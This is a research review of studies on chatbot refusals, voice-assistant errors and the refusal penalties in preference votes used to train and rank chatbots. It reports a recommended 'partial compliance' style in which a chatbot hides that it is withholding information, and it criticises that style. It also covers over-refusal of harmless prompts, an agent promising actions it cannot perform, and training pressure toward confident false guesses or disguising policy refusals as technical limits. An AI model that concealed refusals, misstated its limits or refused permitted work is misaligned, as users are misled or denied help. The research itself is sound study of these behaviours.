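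This work covered two of the four possible causes, inability (a technical limit) and outside constraint (a policy). But each cause had its own study, so the requests could have been the reason if people had reacted more angrily to policy limits. The results show which style of denial people prefer, but not whether they mind one cause more than the other.

The baseline resembled the refusals that chatbots gave at the time. Li and colleagues found 144 refusals that gave no reason among the replies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 72% of them were identical: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models used similar stock sentences. Newer models vary their wording more and usually add a reason, so the style that did worst in 2024 is becoming less typical.

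### A refusal that doesn't look like one

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, adapted three refusal types from Wester and colleagues and added a fourth, which withholds information without admitting it. Each of the 480 US participants asked four chatbots two questions each, and imagined having an assigned reason for asking. For a question about lighting a fire without matches, the reason was either a camping trip or a plan to destroy evidence of a crime. GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance. Each person received four full answers and one refusal of each type, and rated every reply from 1 to 7.

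The table shows average ratings, derived from the regression that Zheng and colleagues report. The examples are ones they gave GPT-4o as a guide.

| Reply | Example | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | A complete, specific answer | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Vague answer | "These processes typically involve several chemical reactions" | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
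| Refusal with a reason | "I cannot assist with that because…" | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Refusal with an alternative | "I can't provide specifics on that topic, but…" | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Bare refusal | "I can't answer that." | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

Giving a reason made a refusal seem much more transparent but raised satisfaction by less than a point. The vague answer, which Zheng and colleagues call "partial compliance", did far better than any open refusal. They recommend it as a way to keep people safe without annoying them.

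The vague answer is the worst of the four for a user who wants to know why the chatbot held back. Zheng and colleagues instructed GPT-4o not to indicate that it was refusing part of the request or limiting its response. A person who reads a few generalities about chemical reactions may conclude that the chatbot knows little chemistry, when it is withholding the details. Yet people rated this reply about as transparent as the refusal that gave its reason. The ratings therefore measure how open a reply seems, and a reply can seem open because it hides the refusal well.

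The questions were also unusually innocent, such as "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?" According to the formal model, people have little reason to suspect inability when a capable chatbot declines an easy question, so participants may have attributed the bare refusals to a rule or a malfunction. Zheng and colleagues didn't ask participants how they explained the refusals. They did ask how disturbed (bothered, hurt or distressed) participants felt, and even bare refusals averaged only about 3.5 out of 7. Someone with a real reason for asking might feel more judged.

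### Whether the motive matters

The user's motive had almost no effect on how ethically appropriate people found the chatbot's reply. It explained less than 0.1% of the variation in their judgments, while the type of reply explained about 22%. People thought it was fine for the chatbot to tell even an arsonist how to light a fire. They may have reasoned that such general advice is harmless whoever asks for it, or they may not have taken the role seriously. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check whether people stayed in role.

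They also conclude that people with a malicious motive reacted worse to refusals than people with an innocent one, but their analysis can't support this. The chatbot refused only malicious requests in one group and only innocent requests in the other, so a person's motive and group together determined whether it refused. The regression therefore can't uniquely divide the effect among motive, group and refusal, and only the total for each situation is meaningful.

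Those totals, which are sums of the published coefficients, don't show the claimed pattern for satisfaction. Compared with a full answer to an innocent request, a bare refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.94 points when the motive was innocent and by 3.28 when it was malicious, so if anything people disliked it more when their motive was innocent. The vague answer lowered satisfaction by about 1.6 points in both cases.

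### True answers, false answers and refusals

Zheng and colleagues compared refusals with good answers, but a chatbot that lacks the information often has to choose between refusing and making something up. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared true answers, hallucinations and refusals. Each of the 599 US participants read 18 questions with replies that GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced beforehand. The questions came from a test of common misconceptions, such as whether sugar makes children hyperactive or what happens if you swallow gum.

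One group saw nine true answers, nine false answers and no refusals. Two other groups saw two refusals, and another two saw four. The rest of the answers these four groups saw were half true and half false. The higher refusal rate, 22%, is close to the 23% of harmless prompts that one model refused in an earlier benchmark.

The chatbot always refused by saying "I'm unable to answer that question" or "I am unable to answer that question". For one group at each rate, it added a reason, either "as I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" or "as I found conflicting information". People rated their satisfaction with each reply and the accuracy of each true or false answer from 1 to 5.

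| Refusals among 18 replies | Satisfaction: true answers | Satisfaction: false answers | Satisfaction: refusals | Accuracy: true answers | Accuracy: false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| 2, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.86 | 3.06 |
| 2, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.89 | 3.05 |
| 4, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 3.92 | 3.11 |
| 4, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 3.91 | 3.16 |

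In every group that saw refusals, people were most satisfied with true answers, less satisfied with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals. Giving a reason for refusing raised satisfaction with rare refusals from 1.23 to 1.91, which was still more than a point below satisfaction with false answers. When refusals were frequent, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference too small to be reliable.

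Nahar and colleagues stress that people preferred the false answers although they rated them less accurate. This doesn't mean that people knowingly chose falsehoods, because the average accuracy rating of 3.06 is the middle of the scale. Many participants must have half believed the false answers, and some probably believed them entirely. To show that people prefer a falsehood they have recognised, the researchers would need to compare each participant's satisfaction with the answers they rated inaccurate to their satisfaction with refusals.

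The wording of the question may have lowered the refusals' scores too. People rated how satisfied they were with "the AI's answer", and a refusal contains no answer. Scores of about 1.2 are also so close to the bottom of the scale that four bare refusals could hardly score worse than two.

It is unclear why giving a reason stopped helping at the higher refusal rate. Each participant in that group saw both reasons twice, in identical words, and may have begun to treat them as stock phrases. That would fit the model's prediction that a reason has little effect on people who think the machine would give it whatever the cause. Or participants may have lost patience with a chatbot that failed to answer so many ordinary questions. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by varying the wording of the reasons while keeping the number of refusals at four.

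### Caution or incompetence

When a chatbot says "I am unable to answer that question," people can interpret it as incompetent, with no answer to give, or as cautious, withholding a possible answer because it may be too unreliable. They should trust its other answers less if they think it is incompetent, and more if they think it is cautious, because a cautious chatbot holds back doubtful answers.

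Nahar and colleagues found neither effect. People rated the answers of a chatbot that sometimes refused about as accurate as those of one that never did, and they didn't think it was more confident in its answers. Their overall evaluation of the chatbot, which combined ratings such as "competent", "trustworthy" and "likable", also didn't differ reliably between the groups. But they put its confidence at roughly 30% when it refused, about 45 percentage points lower than when it answered. So they seem to have taken a refusal as a sign of doubt about that question only.

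This was a sensible response to what they saw. Suppose a chatbot would get 9 of 18 questions right and refuses 4 of the 9 it would get wrong. Nine of its 14 answers are then true, which is 64% rather than the 50% it would get by answering everything, so its refusals are a sign of care. In the experiment, the researchers rotated the refusals across the questions, and half of the remaining answers were false at every refusal rate. The chatbot would decline to say whether tap water is safe to drink and then give a false answer about something else, so its refusals were no reason to trust it more. The experiment shows that people don't automatically take refusal as a sign of care, but it can't show whether they would notice if a chatbot refused only when it was likely to be wrong.

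Participants were divided in their general opinions of AI refusals. After the 18 questions, they rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5. Agreement averaged 2.99 for calling a refusal "a sign of failure" and 3.03 for calling it "a sign of integrity". Answers to both were spread almost as widely as if equal numbers had chosen each point on the scale, so many people held one view or the other firmly. Agreement was higher, averaging 4.12, that it is more ethical to refuse than to risk giving false information, even though the same people had just given actual refusals the lowest satisfaction scores. The 4.12 figure assumes that the published averages are based on the raw answers, as seems likely.

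Part of the disagreement comes from personality. Nahar and colleagues measured *need for cognitive closure*, a preference for definite answers over uncertainty. People who scored high on it rated the chatbot that never refused 0.41 points higher overall than the chatbots that did. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so they may be among the people who most need a chatbot to refuse.

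### Paid raters and prepared questions

The participants in these experiments didn't need the answers. Nahar and colleagues paid people $2.94 for about 17 minutes, and Zheng and colleagues paid $12 an hour. The researchers supplied the questions, and participants couldn't rephrase them or ask the chatbot what it meant. A person with two boxes of medicine on the table would do both, and would have more reason to wonder why the chatbot refused.

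The ranking could change in either direction if people really needed the answer. A refusal does more harm when someone has nowhere else to turn, and a reason such as "I found conflicting information" may then be more useful because it lets the person know to ask a pharmacist. But a false answer also does more harm. Participants who liked a wrong answer about swallowing gum never had to act on it, whereas someone who takes two drugs together on a chatbot's advice may later find out that it was wrong. Satisfaction measured a few seconds after the reply doesn't reflect that discovery.

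Experiments with a single exchange also can't show what happens when a refusal interrupts a longer conversation. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) studies refusals in mental health support and treats them as experiences that develop during an interaction. Someone who has spent an hour describing their distress may take "I'm unable to answer that question" personally, while someone asking about brown sugar probably wouldn't. Studies of the votes people cast on live chatbots' replies to their own requests come closer to situations of real need, but the researchers can't control how the refusals are worded.

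### Changing only the reason

None of the three experiments kept the refusal the same and changed only the reason, from "cannot" to "not allowed" to "will not". Wester and colleagues tested technical limits and policy limits in separate studies. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4o write a new reason for each question and vary its phrasing, so both the cause and the wording differed between replies. Nahar and colleagues kept the wording fixed and found no difference between two reasons, missing information and conflicting information, but both are forms of inability.

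The ambiguity of "can't" makes the missing experiment easy to word, because the same opening fits every reason:

| Type of refusal | Reply |
|---|---|
| Bare | "I can't answer that question." |
| Capacity-based | "I can't answer that question because I don't have the information." |
| Policy-based | "I can't answer that question because the company that runs me doesn't allow it." |
| Ethics-based | "I can't answer that question because I think it would be wrong." |

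*Cannot or Should Not?* points out that existing collections of refusals often cover only the "should not" kind. Researchers would need to write "cannot" refusals themselves or search widely for examples.

Each participant would ask the chatbot a question of their own, and it would decline in one of the four ways. As with a robot's spoken reasons, participants would rate how likely each of the four possible causes was, before and after the reply. They would also rate competence and honesty separately, for both the chatbot and the company. The researchers would record what people did next, such as rewording the question, trying a rival product, asking an expert or giving up.

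In a second condition, the chatbot would first answer a very similar question, which makes it hard to believe that it lacks the information for the next one. The policy-based reason should still be believable, because a rule can allow the chatbot to answer one question but not a similar one.

Such a study would have to be larger than any of the three. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two versions, with the usual 80% chance of success, requires about 175 people per version. Four replies in two conditions make eight versions, so the study would need about 1,400 people.

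## Interviews, diaries and logs on why voice assistants misunderstand

The people who rated chatbot refusals read replies to questions that researchers had given them. Users of voice assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa ask for things they want, such as a timer or a phone call, and have to work out for themselves why a request fails. Researchers have interviewed these users, recorded them at home and studied logs of their requests.

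A spoken request can go wrong at several stages. The device has to detect that someone is addressing it, often from a *wake word* such as "Alexa". Speech recognition software then turns the sound into text, and another program works out what the user wants. Finally, the assistant has to carry out the request, perhaps through another company's app. An error at any stage can lead to the same reply, "Sorry, I didn't get that." Apologies of this kind date back to automated telephone systems, according to *An Analysis of Dialogue Repair in Virtual Voice Assistants* (2023).

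### One apology for different faults

Engineers call such a stock reply a *fallback*. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (Schneider, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) examined six months of fallbacks from a smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people in German-speaking countries. The assistant could place emergency calls, track blood pressure, give medication reminders and answer general questions. About 6–7% of requests ended in a fallback. The researchers sorted 3,030 different utterances by what had gone wrong.

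| What led to the fallback | Share of utterances |
|---|---|
| Speech or noise that nobody meant for the assistant | 70.6% |
| A clear request for something the assistant could do | 24.1% |
| A clear request for something it couldn't do | 3.4% |
| A vague request, or several requests at once | 1.9% |

Of the 892 utterances that people did intend for the watch, 82% asked for something it could do. So a wearer who took the apology to mean that the watch lacked the function would usually have been wrong. In one example, the speech software confused "Tassen" (cups) with "Tasten" (buttons). The researchers had removed exact duplicates, so the shares show how varied the failures were rather than how often each occurred. They also had to judge from a transcript what each speaker had meant.

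A simple classifier could separate intended from unintended speech 91% of the time, so an assistant could ignore background talk. Software could also sort the remaining requests, then explain that a function is missing or ask the user to clarify an unclear request. Schneider and colleagues didn't test whether such replies would help users.

In *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024), a month-long study in people's homes, about 44% of 414 requests for information led to an error. A first retry fixed about one in five of these errors, though people didn't always retry. Participants got no better at fixing errors over the month. Only about 22% of all errors were listening errors, in which the device didn't respond, caught part of the request or transcribed it wrongly.

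Sometimes retrying cannot work. The University of Washington describes a tablet game in which young children had to talk to a duck to make it quack. The researchers' recording software had accidentally stopped the tablet from picking up speech, and they ended up with more than 100 recordings of children trying to get an answer.

### Whom users blame

Logs can help researchers find the cause of an error, but they don't record what the user thought it was. Luger and Sellen (2016), in *Like Having a Really bad PA*, interviewed 14 regular users of Siri, Google Now and Microsoft's Cortana. Users who described themselves as technically knowledgeable tended to blame the technology when a task failed. One of them, a data analyst, said he was forgiving because he knew how hard speech recognition was. Users with less technical knowledge more often blamed themselves, for example for using the wrong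 words, and some said failures made them feel stupid or slow.

The less technical users had also started with higher expectations, which the Bayesian model suggests could lead to self-blame. Someone who thinks the assistant is very capable will find its inability an unlikely explanation for a failure, so their own mistake seems more likely. Someone who knows that speech recognition often fails has less reason to look for a mistake of their own. This is only a possible explanation, because the pattern comes from 14 people who assessed their own technical knowledge.

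Cowan, Pantidi and colleagues (2017), in *What can I help you with?*, held focus groups with 20 people, most of whom rarely or never used Siri. The day before, each had tried six tasks with it, such as sending a text. Many blamed the failures on noise or on Siri's trouble with accents. One person said they clearly repeated "meal" but Siri kept transcribing "mail". Nearly all rated their own technical skill as intermediate or advanced, so their tendency to blame Siri fits Luger and Sellen's pattern. They may also have found it easier to blame an absent machine than to admit a mistake in front of a group.

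Users in these studies talk mostly about hearing and pronunciation, although such errors were a minority in the later study of older adults. In *Ignorance is Bliss?* (2022), owners of voice assistants explained in their own words how an assistant works, and many said that errors happened because the device had "misheard" an instruction. They had just read an explanation of the technology, which may have shaped their wording. Listening errors are also easier to recognise, because users can see a wrong word on a phone screen but may not be able to see that the assistant guessed wrongly what they wanted. Speech recognition has also improved since the early interviews, so the users of 2014 may have been right about their own assistants.

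### From explanation to tactic

How users explain a misunderstanding is often linked to how they try to fix it. These examples come from Luger and Sellen's interviews and Cowan and colleagues' focus groups.

| What the user thinks | What the user does |
|---|---|
| It only searches for keywords | Says "weather" instead of asking a question |
| It has trouble with my pronunciation | Speaks slowly and over-clearly, or changes accent |
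| It takes a pause for the end of the request | Plans the whole sentence before speaking |
| It can't connect one request with the next | Stops asking follow-up questions |
| It will never be any good at this | Goes back to typing |

Most of Luger and Sellen's interviewees settled on a low opinion of the assistant after it failed at an important task two to six times. They then used it only for simple jobs, such as reminders, and avoided tasks in which an error would be embarrassing. Several wouldn't let it make a phone call in case it rang the wrong person.

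Home recordings show people testing explanations together. At one family's dinner table, a mother asked Alexa to "set us a family quiz", and it replied that it couldn't find the answer to her question. Her daughter tried again without "us", and her son added "please". Alexa offered a quiz only after the father said "enable family quiz". The likely problem was the word "set", which the first three attempts had all kept. Alexa had treated an instruction as a question, and its replies didn't indicate that the verb might be the problem.

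A voice assistant can give users more information about a misunderstanding by acting on it than by apologizing. Erin Beneteau, a speech-language pathologist, and her colleagues gave Amazon Echo Dots to ten families who had never owned such a device. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Alexa, Let's Work on Your Communication Skills* reports that all ten had communication breakdowns, and that replies such as "hmmm…I'm not sure" didn't show them what had gone wrong. But when a child asked Alexa to "count in Spanish", it gave the Spanish word for "count", which showed how it had interpreted the request.

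Myers, Furqan and colleagues (2018), in *Patterns for How Users Overcome Obstacles in Voice User Interfaces*, watched 12 people use a voice-controlled calendar over three sessions. The calendar's errors in processing their language were the most common obstacle, but other obstacles were more likely to frustrate or confuse them. Participants tended to guess at a better command instead of using the visual aids or recalling what they had learned.

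In a follow-up, *Try, Try, Try Again*, Myers, Laris Pardo and colleagues (2021) studied the order in which people tried different wordings. They analysed 2,800 utterances from 50 people doing ten calendar tasks, and labelled each new attempt as repeating, simplifying, changing the keyword, adding detail or starting again. People typically changed details, such as a date or time, before they changed the keyword. If "Plan an event" failed, a user might say "Plan an event tomorrow at 3 PM". The researchers take this as a sign that people were unsure how to structure a request and which details to include, but transcripts can't show whether people were thinking about this or just trying things out.

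In *Communication Breakdowns With Voice Assistants*, Mavrina et al. (2022) found that both children and adults repeated misunderstood requests less often over time. They may have learned that the same words tend to produce the same error.

This evidence doesn't establish that users' explanations cause their tactics. People often speak more slowly to a voice assistant before anything has gone wrong, so a user may do so out of habit and think of a reason only when an interviewer asks. A diary entry written minutes after a failure would depend less on memory, but keeping a diary could make people look for causes. An experiment could test whether explanations affect tactics by giving users different explanations for the same staged error and comparing what they do next.

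Interviews also can't show how common a belief is. Luger and Sellen recruited people who used an assistant regularly, and Cowan and colleagues recruited from a university. People who gave up after the first failure may explain that failure differently.

### Accent and dialect

The usual measure of speech recognition is the *word error rate*, the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) recounts a 2020 finding by Koenecke and colleagues that five prominent systems had a significantly higher average rate for speakers of African American English than for white Americans. According to Newswise's *machine listening making speech recognition systems more inclusive*, the systems misrecognized four in ten words spoken by Black men.

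African American English is a dialect with its own rules of grammar and pronunciation. Speakers may drop the last in a group of consonants, so that "cold" sounds like "coal". *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* cites a study of speakers in the Pacific Northwest in which this feature caused the most dialect-related errors. It also cites evidence that recognition gets worse around "habitual be", a verb form that marks an action or state as usual. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025) attributes part of the problem to training data that often lack the dialect's changing sounds, words and grammar.

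Later tests still find accuracy gaps between groups of speakers. *Decoding disparities* (2024) used recordings of patients talking to nurses at home. The average word error rate was 59% for Amazon's general transcription service and 84% for OpenAI's Whisper, and both transcribed white patients more accurately than Black patients. These conversations are much harder to transcribe than a request for a timer. Speech Technology's *Minorities More Vulnerable to Speech Recognition Inaccuracy* describes a test in which people read aloud from podcast material. Whisper and two other models transcribed standard American English significantly better than African American English, Chicano English or Spanglish, a mixture of Spanish and English. Reading aloud limits differences in word choice, so pronunciation probably explains much of that gap.

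These tests measure transcription, so they don't show how often an assistant fails to do what someone asks. An assistant can fail at a short request because it got one word wrong, but may still carry out a long one correctly despite several errors.

*Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) points out that a system may not attempt to recognise Wolof, Igbo or Haitian Creole. There is then no error rate to measure for speakers of these languages. The device can't help them, partly because of its maker's decision about which languages to support.

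*I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) found that recognition errors made African American users think about their race and where they came from, and left them feeling that the technology was not made for them. They changed how they spoke to get better results. In *It’s Kind of Like Code-Switching*, Black older adults who used a voice assistant to look for health information compared changing their speech in this way to *code-switching*, changing one's way of speaking to suit the listener.

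People with opposite explanations for a misunderstanding can therefore behave the same way. One of Luger and Sellen's interviewees who blames her own unclear speech may slow down and pronounce every word carefully, and so may someone who thinks the company never tested its product on people like her. Logs of their retries would look much the same, although the first feels inadequate and the second feels excluded.

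In *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?*, Wenzel and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 108 Black and white participants to a voice assistant programmed to make either many or few errors. Black participants who met many errors were more self-conscious, had lower self-esteem and rated the technology less favourably than those who met few. White participants didn't show this pattern. The programmed errors didn't depend on how anyone spoke, so worse recognition of Black speakers can't explain the difference. It may come from what an error means to someone whom people or machines have often misunderstood, but these measures don't show how participants explained the errors.

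*Designing for Harm Reduction* (2024) asked multicultural users to write the error messages they would like to receive. A few had spoken of blame and shame over errors. Participants wrote messages in which the assistant apologized and took responsibility. Such messages could reduce self-blame, but they would also need to explain the cause of the error for users to do anything differently.

Dialect is only one reason software may misunderstand someone's speech. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) followed an adult with Down syndrome who used the assistant at home for nine months. Alexa handled atypical speech poorly, depended on particular wordings and lost track of context between turns. Someone who runs into all three problems is unlikely to find out which one caused a given failure.

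### Whether an assistant ever seems unwilling

Users occasionally describe a failing assistant as if it had feelings or motives. At the family dinner, a long silence followed one request, and the daughter said, "she didn't like that". One of Luger and Sellen's interviewees sarcastically thanked Siri and swore that it replied just as sarcastically. Cowan and colleagues mention an earlier study in which children whose speech Siri didn't recognise spoke louder, paused after each word or threatened Siri. A threat makes sense only if the listener could choose to cooperate, but children may also threaten a toy without believing it can listen.

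These remarks don't show that people believed the assistant was refusing to help. The family was laughing and kept changing its wording, which suggests it was looking for the right command. Luger and Sellen's less technical interviewees described their assistants in more human terms, but they were also the ones who tended to blame themselves. However, the published accounts focus on use and frustration, and interviewers who don't ask whether an assistant seemed unwilling may not hear about it.

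In *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, Mercurio, Baughan and Ma (2023) collected 199 failures and had people rate the assistant's ability and its *benevolence*, roughly whether it means well. Both ratings were higher after failures due to ambiguity than after failures in which the assistant only partly matched what the user wanted. This may be because people blame an assistant less when the request itself was unclear.

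Several people in Cowan and colleagues' focus groups complained that Siri opened Apple Maps instead of the map app they preferred, and one said it was "limited by its Appleness". They thought Apple had restricted which apps Siri worked with, not that Siri was unable or unwilling to give directions. One of them had stopped asking it for directions. Many also believed that Apple recorded everything they said, but they gave this as a reason not to trust Siri with information, not as an explanation of its errors.

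### Assistants built on language models

An older assistant that doesn't recognise a request usually apologises, so the user knows something went wrong. A language model can reply fluently to almost anything. Schneider and colleagues cite evidence that such models often silently assume what a user meant instead of asking a useful question. The user may then notice the misunderstanding only if the answer looks odd.

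*Having Lunch Now* (2025) studied an agent, built on a language model, that started conversations with people about their plans for the day. The agent still misunderstood people, but it also promised actions it couldn't perform, misjudged when to end a conversation, stuck to its own agenda and failed to make its abilities clear. If it promises a reminder it can't send, the user notices a problem only hours later, when the reminder doesn't arrive, and may suspect a muted phone or a lost connection before realizing that the agent can't send reminders.

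The old repair tactics may also work differently with language models. Repeating a request to an early version of Siri gave the software another chance to recognise the words, but a language model may treat a follow-up as a challenge to its answer. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) tested how models handle corrections in four-turn typed conversations and found that each was unreliable in its own way. In one exchange, a DeepSeek model pointed out a problem in the question but still answered wrongly, and corrected itself only after the user objected. Some of the students who described hallucinations had also seen chatbots accept their mistaken objections. A changed answer may therefore be a real correction or a response to pressure, and asking again won't necessarily show which.

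## Refusals in the votes used to train and rank chatbots

On some public websites, two chatbots answer each request and the user votes for the better reply. Unlike someone whose voice assistant fails, these users see how a rival handled the same request. Companies use such votes to rank and train chatbots, so how voters judge refusals can affect how often later chatbots refuse.

### From votes to scores

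*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the most widely cited of these sites, which later became LMArena and then Arena. A user types any request, two unnamed models reply side by side, and the user picks one or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes.

The site ranks chatbots with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each one a score s and assumes that

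P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

Two chatbots with equal scores each win half the time. The formula also works for two styles of reply. If refusals win 20% of their contests against full answers, then 1 + e^gap equals 5, so the gap is the natural logarithm of 4, and refusals score about 1.39 units below full answers.

Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers use preference data because they can't write a formula for what people want from a reply. They use this data to train a *reward model*, which predicts which reply people will prefer, usually with the same formula applied to single replies. They then adjust the chatbot to produce higher-scoring replies. In the example, training would make the chatbot less likely to refuse, even where refusing was right. LMArena tells its voters that their preferences have already changed how companies train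 models and which ones they release.

### Refusals in 50,000 contests

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) measured how refusals fared in 49,938 Chatbot Arena contests, each with one request, two replies and a vote. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a program on them to sort the rest. The program agreed with the hand labels on 88% of the replies held back for testing.

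In a *technical* refusal, the model cites one of its limits, such as having no access to the current gold price. In an *ethical* refusal, it cites legal, moral or safety concerns. In a *disclaimer*, it mentions a limit or concern but still attempts the task.

| Type of reply | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
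| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

After adjusting for the models involved and the length of their replies, Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowered a reply's chance of winning the vote by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21.

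Pasch's "ethical" class includes more than ethics-based refusals, which call a request wrong. One of its examples is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request", a reply to a question about hacking a computer that gives no reason. Because the class mixes bare, policy-based and ethics-based refusals, its low win rate doesn't show that voters particularly dislike moral objections.

The penalty was smaller when the request was clearly sensitive. OpenAI's moderation software did not flag 70% of the requests that led to ethical refusals. These unflagged requests included jokes and questions about cheating in video games, and refusals of them won 7% of the time, compared with 11% for flagged requests. Refusals won 15% of the time when the request involved illegal activities and 17% when it involved hate speech, though the hate speech figure is based on only 41 refusals. Even for flagged requests,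 refusals lost about four times as often as they won.

Longer ethical refusals also did better, by 9 points for each standard deviation of length. Refusals closer in content to the request gained 1.6 points for each standard deviation of similarity. Pasch concludes that developers should avoid stock phrases and give reasons or alternatives. But longer replies in general did about 8 points better, so voters may have been rewarding length rather than the explanation. Length made no reliable difference to technical refusals.

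### AI judges and other voters

Developers often replace human voters with a language model that picks the better reply. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, gave the same contests to GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B. The AI judges declared fewer ties than people did. This raised win rates for every kind of reply, so the ratio of wins to losses is a fairer comparison.

| Type of reply | Human voters | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
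|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Technical refusal | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Ethical refusal | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

People penalised ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both AI judges penalised technical refusals more. Pasch suspects that safety training led the judges to favour ethical refusals, but had no access to that training. Another possible reason is that an AI judge has no use for the answer, unlike someone who came to the site with a question. This can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-4o was about as harsh on technical refusals as people were once Pasch adjusted for length and other features.

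Human voters also differ from one another. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven collections of preference data. They trained software to find recurring differences between paired replies, had a language model describe each difference in words, and estimated how much each one affected the vote. On LMArena, the strongest preference was against refusals, which lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 points. By contrast, in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, replies that went along with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing were 14 points less likely to win.

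*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that refusal alone barely distinguishes the chosen replies in HH-RLHF from the rejected ones. This is compatible with the result from Movva and colleagues. They also found that raters in that dataset disliked replies that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question, so approval of some refusals could cancel out dislike of others.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that general Arena votes, unlike votes in other datasets, don't appear to favour more polite replies. They also show little or no preference for less harmful ones. Developers who mix Arena votes with those datasets are training a model on conflicting preferences about when to refuse.

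### Pressure to guess or to soften

If the chatbot with no data on drug interactions admits this, its reply is a technical refusal, and technical refusals won only 13% of contests against normal replies. A confident guess counts as a normal reply, so training on voters' choices will favour guessing unless voters notice that the guess is wrong. People in the controlled experiment similarly rated false answers above refusals. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on HH-RLHF may learn to avoid any expression of uncertainty, and cite earlier evidence that training on this dataset makes models overconfident.

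The pressure may be weaker when a false claim is easy to check. On LMArena, replies claiming the model could generate images did 3 points worse than replies admitting it couldn't. A voter can notice a missing picture more easily than a false statement about two medicines.

Votes also favour softer wording. Disclaimers won about a quarter of their contests against normal replies, far more than refusals did, so a chatbot does better by expressing a concern and then answering than by refusing. It might also gain by presenting a rule as a technical limit, since voters punished technical refusals less than moral ones. An AI judge would reward the opposite, giving a moral reason when the chatbot actually lacks information. Pasch didn't test whether training has either effect, and the two kinds of refusal were responses to different requests.

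Refusals made up about 6% of the replies in Pasch's data, but a small number of votes can have a large effect on safety. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Arena votes and tested whether it could pick the safe reply from several options. The model chose correctly 8.9% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. When they reversed up to 1,000 votes in which people had most clearly chosen an unsafe answer over a refusal, accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no loss on the other abilities they tested.

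The same correction changed the ranking, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet gaining 112 points on the Elo scale, a rescaled version of the Bradley-Terry scores. A gain of that size would turn an even match into one that the model wins 66% of the time. Reversing votes replaces the voters' judgement with the researchers', which is defensible for requests to cause harm but harder to justify for requests for edgy jokes.

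### Separate safety scores and safe completions

Developers can also score safety separately, so that a dangerous answer doesn't win just because it is popular. OpenAI's rule-based rewards divide a safety policy into clauses and score each reply against them. Safe RLHF limits a separate harm score while the model learns to be helpful. A separate score can also discourage needless refusals. For harmless requests, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages the scores of an ordinary reward model and an AI judge that checks whether the reply is a refusal.

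OpenAI used a different approach, *safe completions*, for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. When someone asked in neutral terms for details of how to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, OpenAI's o3 supplied them. When a request for the same details sounded slightly more suspicious, o3 replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

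A model trained on safe completions learns three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests fully, gives only general guidance when the details would be risky, and otherwise declines with a brief reason and alternatives. During reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own replies, the score is

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both factors between 0 and 1. Suppose that a detailed answer to the pyrotechnics question scores 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, and a safe overview with useful alternatives 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Multiplying the scores stops helpfulness from making up for a severe safety violation, but also makes a bare refusal a poor choice.

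Yuan and colleagues had three to five reviewers compare each pair of replies to 2,000 ChatGPT requests on topics related to illegal behaviour. When two models differed only in their safety training, reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model more helpful 30% of the time. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. GPT-5 beat o3 on helpfulness by 56% to 32%, but those models differed in many other ways.

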